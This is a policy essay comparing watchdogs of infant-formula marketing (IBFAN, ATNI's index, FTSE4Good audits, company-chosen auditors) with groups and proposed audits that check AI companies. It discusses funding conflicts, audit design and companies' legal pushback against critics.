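IBFAN (2010) bars its member groups from taking money or gifts from baby food companies or their foundations, and each group has to promise this in writing. It also refuses money from the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition (GAIN), a foundation that works with food companies. IBFAN mainly worries that such money would bias its judgement. It adds that a donor may be in conflict with another campaign it supports.

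This policy leaves IBFAN free to accuse any company, but it doesn't make IBFAN neutral. Its members already believe that formula marketing harms babies, and some of them organise the Nestlé boycott.

Independence doesn't make a company act on a watchdog's findings, either. According to Baby Milk Action (2014), IBFAN's British member, Nestlé counted 130 alleged violations in one of IBFAN's global reports and said it would act on only four because about 90% of the practices complied with its own policies. Danone, by contrast, said it had already acted to stop half of the violations IBFAN attributed to it.

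### The Access to Nutrition Initiative's index

The Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI) is a non-profit funded by governments and philanthropies that scores food companies. Its *BMS Marketing Index 2024* (2024) covers 18 companies that sell breast-milk substitutes. Each company gets one score for its policies and another for its marketing in up to five countries: China, Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam and the United States.

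ATNI's *The BMS and CF Marketing Indexes 2024 Methodology* (2024) explains how this works:

1. Researchers compare the company's published policies with the Code. The company can comment on the draft twice and supply more evidence, under a non-disclosure agreement if it wants one.
2. ATNI reduces the policy score if the company drops its own rules wherever national law is weaker. A company that does this everywhere loses 90% of its score. The penalty shrinks by 0.9 percentage points for each 1% of sales in markets where the company sticks to its rules.
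3. Contractors search websites, social media, television and product labels for breaches. ATNI doesn't tell the companies which countries it has chosen until it has collected the data.

If a company's infant formula policy earns 60%, but the company upholds it only in markets that provide half of its sales, the penalty removes 45% of that score, leaving 33%. A similar rule would be appropriate for AI companies that promise more in their voluntary frameworks than in the documents they file under SB 53.

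FrieslandCampina had the highest score, at 37%, and eight companies scored zero. ATNI recorded 1,614 breaches, of which 290 involved Danone's products and 219 Nestlé's. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024) gives Nestlé 35.7% for its policies but only 6.6% for its marketing. SaferAI's ratings of AI safety frameworks include no equivalent score for what companies do in practice.

IBFAN nevertheless accuses ATNI of flattering the companies. In *2016 Access to Nutrition Index (ATNI) launch for Academics and International NGOs* (2016), Baby Milk Action complained that ATNI works closely with the companies it monitors, that its board included a former Unilever director, and that most of its money came from the Gates Foundation, which had large investments in food companies. It also said that ATNI reported problems with a "spin" that the largest companies could accept.

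Companies use the index to promote themselves, even though a score of 37% is hardly flattering. Vitafoods Insights reported that Nestlé cited its second place in the 2021 edition as outside recognition of its compliance system. ATNI itself concluded in that edition that the nine companies' marketing was "far from being aligned" with WHO's recommendations. In 2024 FrieslandCampina celebrated what it called a high level of compliance with local regulations, according to Food Business Gulf, although ATNI had not assessed compliance with local law that year. A ranking puts some company first even when every company fails, so Anthropic could advertise its C+ in the same way.

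ATNI replies in *How we work* that it takes no money from the private sector and that talking to companies it disagrees with has led to improvements. Some companies don't find its index flattering. Reckitt, a British manufacturer, complained that the index gave it no credit for the "closeness" of its formula to breast milk. The Code tells companies not to print such claims on labels.

The method keeps changing, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to track a company. Danone scored 46% in 2018 and 68% in 2021, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* (2021). In 2024 it scored 23.5%. Tougher scoring probably explains much of the fall, so the figures don't show whether Danone's marketing got worse. B Lab, which certifies companies as socially responsible, used the 2021 index to decide whether certain formula companies were eligible. It is now revising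 its standards because the index has changed so much.

ATNI also stopped visiting shops and clinics for the 2024 edition, when it doubled the number of companies it covered. It can now count thousands of online posts but cannot see a sales representative giving a doctor a gift.

### FTSE4Good and its audits

FTSE4Good is a stock market index of companies that meet certain ethical standards. FTSE Russell, part of the London Stock Exchange Group, runs it for investors. At first, the index excluded every formula company accused of breaking the Code, which meant all of them. FTSE Russell's *Providing Context to the FTSE4Good BMS Verification Process* (2015) argues that this policy gave the index no influence, because no company had a realistic hope of getting in.

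FTSE therefore loosened its criteria. Under the 2010 version, a company's policies had to match the Code only in 149 countries with high rates of child death or malnutrition. Elsewhere, the company only had to follow national law. The criteria covered milks for babies under twelve months, other foods for babies under six months, and bottles and teats, but not toddler milks. Nestlé joined in 2011, and Danone and Reckitt joined later.

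Members have to accept audits, which the accounting firm PwC carried out. The companies didn't pay for them. GAIN covered part of the cost of the first two rounds, and the Gates Foundation then took over. FTSE told the company in advance which countries the auditors would visit, so that staff would be available for interviews. It gave about four weeks' notice in the first round and one week by the third.

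Even short notice of an audit gave Danone's staff in Thailand time to prepare for it. Makepeace (2017), who ran FTSE Russell, wrote to Danone's chief executive that the company's representatives had visited health facilities in the days before the auditors arrived, and had removed promotional material or warned the facilities about the audit. He wrote that this was "not in the spirit of this process". FTSE's expert group still concluded that Danone was "on balance" in compliance.

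The next round of audits avoided the problem. PwC's *Breast Milk Substitutes marketing criteria assessment* (2021), a report on Nestlé in the Philippines, describes how the research firm Westat visited 43 health facilities and 43 shops before anyone told Nestlé which country was being audited. PwC gave a week's notice only for its interviews at Nestlé's offices.

The 2017 audit of Danone also found that in some cases the company calculated staff bonuses from formula sales, a practice that IBFAN's volunteers would have struggled to find. Under Article 8 of the Code, companies should not do this, but Danone's own policy allowed it.

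Baby Milk Action's strongest evidence against FTSE4Good concerns the boycott of Nestlé. In July 2010 the United Reformed Church, a British denomination, voted to continue its boycott but expected to stop if FTSE4Good admitted the company. FTSE loosened its criteria that September and admitted Nestlé the following March, and the church ended its boycott. In 2014 Nestlé's chairman told The Guardian that FTSE's audits proved the company complied with the Code. FTSE had to ask Nestlé more than once to stop implying this.

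So FTSE4Good gained some influence over Nestlé, while the campaigners lost an ally. The two sides also didn't cooperate much. FTSE reports that in the second and third rounds, several non-governmental organisations declined to meet the auditors, so the auditors lacked evidence that local campaigners may well have had.

FTSE Russell has since handed most of this work to ATNI. According to FTSE Russell's *2021 Update on BMS Verification Data Used for the FTSE4Good Index Series* (2021), that was the last year it would publish the audit reports on its own site.

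### Auditors chosen by the company

Nestlé tried a different kind of checker during the first boycott. In the spring of 1982, it set up the Nestlé Infant Formula Audit Commission to monitor whether the company was following the Code. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, chaired the commission. That October, he appeared at a Nestlé press conference and praised the company's willingness to change. Multinational Monitor's *Nestle Claiming New Reforms* (1982) suggested that Nestlé had mainly stepped up its public relations.

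Muskie and Greenwald (1986), in *The Nestle Infant Formula Audit Commission as a Model*, called the commission "instrumental" in settling the dispute. Muskie was judging his own work, and *Action for Corporate Accountability*, a guide to the campaigners' papers, describes the commission as only "purportedly independent". The boycott was probably the main reason Nestlé wanted a settlement, but the commission may have made it easier to give way, since executives could accept a finding from Muskie, a former secretary of state, more comfortably than a demand from boycotters.

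A company can also influence an audit by choosing what the auditors look at. In July 2012, Danone bought an Indian baby food business from Wockhardt. A whistleblower later claimed that in the months after the sale, sales representatives gave doctors cash and gifts to promote its formula. Company documents that journalists saw appeared to show payments of around 15,000 rupees, or $240.

In August 2013 Danone ordered an audit. The auditors reported finding no payments to doctors, but they had looked only at payments and invoices from March to August 2013. The whistleblower told FoodNavigator-Asia (*Nutricia India at ‘risk of non-compliance’ with IMS Act*, 2014) that Danone already knew of the allegations, that the auditors should have examined the second half of 2012, and that their sample was small for a business with more than 400 staff.

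Danone declined to comment on these claims, and nobody seems to have proved them. Danone may have had an innocent reason, since a company that has just absorbed another business may want to know what its staff are doing now. *Danone Group 'trying to whitewash' Nutricia India marketing practices* (Astley, 2014) reported that Patti Rundall of Baby Milk Action had accused Danone of a "cover-up". BPNI asked the Indian government to investigate. Whatever Danone intended, the auditors could truthfully report finding no payments because nobody had asked them to look at the months in question. OpenAI created a similar risk by limiting the dates that METR could investigate, though METR disclosed those limits.

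Other company-paid audits have been more useful. Reckitt hires Bureau Veritas, an inspection firm, to check its marketing in two countries a year. In Mexico, the auditors interviewed 29 employees, reviewed company records and looked at 40 shops. Bureau Veritas' *Independent assessment report of Reckitt Benckiser Plc’s marketing practices in Mexico* found that Reckitt gave its sales team separate incentives for selling infant formula. It also found that Reckitt paid a fee to make its formula available through private health insurers, which let some families buy it at a reduced price.

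The audit had obvious limits. Reckitt supplied the list of health workers for a telephone survey, and only 11 people responded. Bureau Veritas didn't base any findings on the survey, because the answers might lack supporting evidence. The firm also declined to give a definitive opinion on whether Reckitt's Mexican business was following its own policy. In its *Response and Corrective Action Plan on the 2024 Bureau Veritas Assessments* (2025), Reckitt accepted the finding on bonuses and promised to review them, but it rejected the finding on the insurance fee and planned no action. Still, the auditors criticised their client over practices that no shopper could see, and Reckitt published what they found.

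The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their emissions. In an experiment with 473 factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the economists made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to the payment alone.

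### Who funds the AI watchdogs?

None of the main groups that check AI companies charges the companies for its verdicts, but most have some connection that a critic could object to:

| Group | Where the money comes from | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Donations; it has said that it gets nothing from Musk or OpenAI's other competitors | It campaigns against the companies it monitors |
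| Future of Life Institute | Mostly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum; Musk gave $10 million in 2015 | Musk runs xAI, and the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic |
| SaferAI | Philanthropic grants | It helped G42 write the framework that it later rated |
| METR | Donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists | It has used free model access and computing credits from AI companies, and its founder used to work at OpenAI |

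Musk's donation doesn't seem to have helped xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's latest index. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is harder to dismiss because Anthropic came first. However, outside experts decided the grades, and Anthropic also does well on other organizations' scorecards. Readers can't check whether one expert was unusually generous, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

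One of those experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation and has clashed with OpenAI. OpenAI came second even though she might be expected to mark it down. The institute also campaigns on AI policy and grades companies partly on how they respond to safety regulation. A company that opposes a law for honest reasons could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the people grading it.

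A broader criticism is that a few wealthy people, some with a stake in Anthropic, pay for much of the work on AI safety. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suits it. Critics can easily extend that accusation to watchdogs whose donors have also invested in Anthropic. The Midas Project has attacked Anthropic as well as its competitors, which is some evidence that the criticism doesn't apply to every group.

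Anthropic's stock market listing will make it harder for an AI watchdog to avoid money tied to the companies it checks. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and many employees own shares and care about AI safety. IBFAN's policy covers companies and their foundations, but an AI watchdog would also have to decide whether to accept a personal donation from an engineer with $20 million of Anthropic shares. Refusing would be safest, but it could lose the watchdog some of its most willing donors.

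Watchdogs should at least disclose such money early. Epoch AI, a research group, built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Nobody proved that OpenAI had misused its access, but many people trusted the score less, and Epoch admitted it should have been more open.

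### The auditors promised at the White House

The external auditors that six AI companies promised in September 2026 will be much more like Bureau Veritas than METR. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. The auditors report to a committee of the board, and the companies don't have to publish anything. By contrast, Reckitt lets the public read its auditors' findings alongside its own reply.

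The small number of clients is another problem. If one firm audited all six companies for equal fees, losing one client would cost it a sixth of its income. A large accounting firm could absorb the loss more easily, though it might also hope to sell other services to the companies it audits.

The first AI auditors may also have little more than each company's own rules to compare its controls with, whereas PwC had a list of 103 principles for Nestlé. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass.

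The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to fill this gap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI wants to develop standards for auditors and doesn't plan to audit companies itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is similar to the limited outside testing that companies already allow, while the highest would be rigorous enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty.

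Labels like these would help the public, who might otherwise assume that any audit was thorough. PwC warned in its report on Nestlé that its work was not "an assurance service" under professional standards, but few people who saw Nestlé's claims about FTSE4Good would have read that warning. AVERI has its own funding problem because its donors include employees of frontier AI companies and a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

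Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and private bodies licensed by the government would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could produce better tests than a government department would. But AI companies, like the factories in Gujarat, could choose who checked them and would be tempted to pick the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences. Illinois law will soon require audits, which should at least stop a company from cancelling them after a bad result.

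### How companies have fought back

Nestlé took its critics to court before the Code existed. In 1974 a small Swiss group translated *The Baby Killer* into German under a new title meaning "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé sued for libel in Bern over the title and three accusations in the text. By the end of the trial it had dropped every complaint except the one about the title.

In June 1976 the judge ruled for Nestlé on that point, because the group couldn't show that the company was legally responsible for killing anyone. He fined 13 members of the group 300 francs each, but he also told Nestlé to rethink its advertising. The case had kept the story in the newspapers for two years, and the American boycott began a year after the ruling. Nestlé would probably have done better to ignore the pamphlet. The group could have avoided the conviction by keeping Muller's original title.

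OpenAI's dispute with its critics arose from Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure. In 2025 the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits. The recipients included the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and LASST, which later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home.

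Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. Several of the groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, and Encode had filed a brief in his lawsuit. OpenAI's questions were fair, because Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute and a company is entitled to know whether a competitor is paying its critics.

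But the demands went much further than was necessary to find out whether Musk had paid the groups. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI asked for the names of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Calvin said OpenAI wanted Encode's private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode supported. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good.

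Johnston reported that his group had trouble buying insurance because of the dispute. Without insurance, few small groups would risk a lawsuit from a company as large as OpenAI. Former employees might also hesitate to talk to a watchdog that could have to hand over their names.

The subpoenas didn't silence the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 the following February and again in September. Nobody would know if they had deterred others from starting similar groups. India's law protects the four organisations it names from being sued for good-faith actions under it. A similar rule in California wouldn't have stopped these subpoenas, because OpenAI was gathering documents for its case against Musk and wasn't suing the groups. Watchdogs would be better protected if judges limited such demands to questions about funding and donors set up a shared legal defence fund.

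### Matching the checker to the task

Campaign groups are the best choice for checking promises that anyone can verify, such as a promise to publish a report or to keep a model under a stated limit. The Midas Project, for example, can make an accusation within days and without anyone's permission. It should disclose its donors and refuse money from AI companies, because a company that can't easily defend its conduct will question the group's funding instead.

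Indexes are more useful for comparing companies and following them over time. An index needs to keep its method stable, or publish new scores alongside results from the old method, so that readers can interpret a change like Danone's. It should also score what a company promises and what it does separately. ATNI's two scores for Nestlé are far more informative than a single grade would be.

Only someone with inside access can check whether an AI company protects its model weights or monitors the agents its staff use. METR has gained such access without charging for it, but so far only by invitation. Paid auditors could do this work regularly and on a larger scale. The bonuses that auditors found at Danone and Reckitt are good evidence that professional auditors find hidden breaches even when a company co-operates only because it has to or wants a good report.

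But the company shouldn't choose the auditor, the dates or the sample. A government or an independent body could collect a fee from every frontier developer and assign the auditors itself, as in Gujarat. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, they would raise $60 million, more than three times METR's grant from the Audacious Project. The fee would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion. In their public reports, the auditors could leave out details that would help a thief steal the weights, but they should give their conclusions and list anything the company wouldn't let them see.
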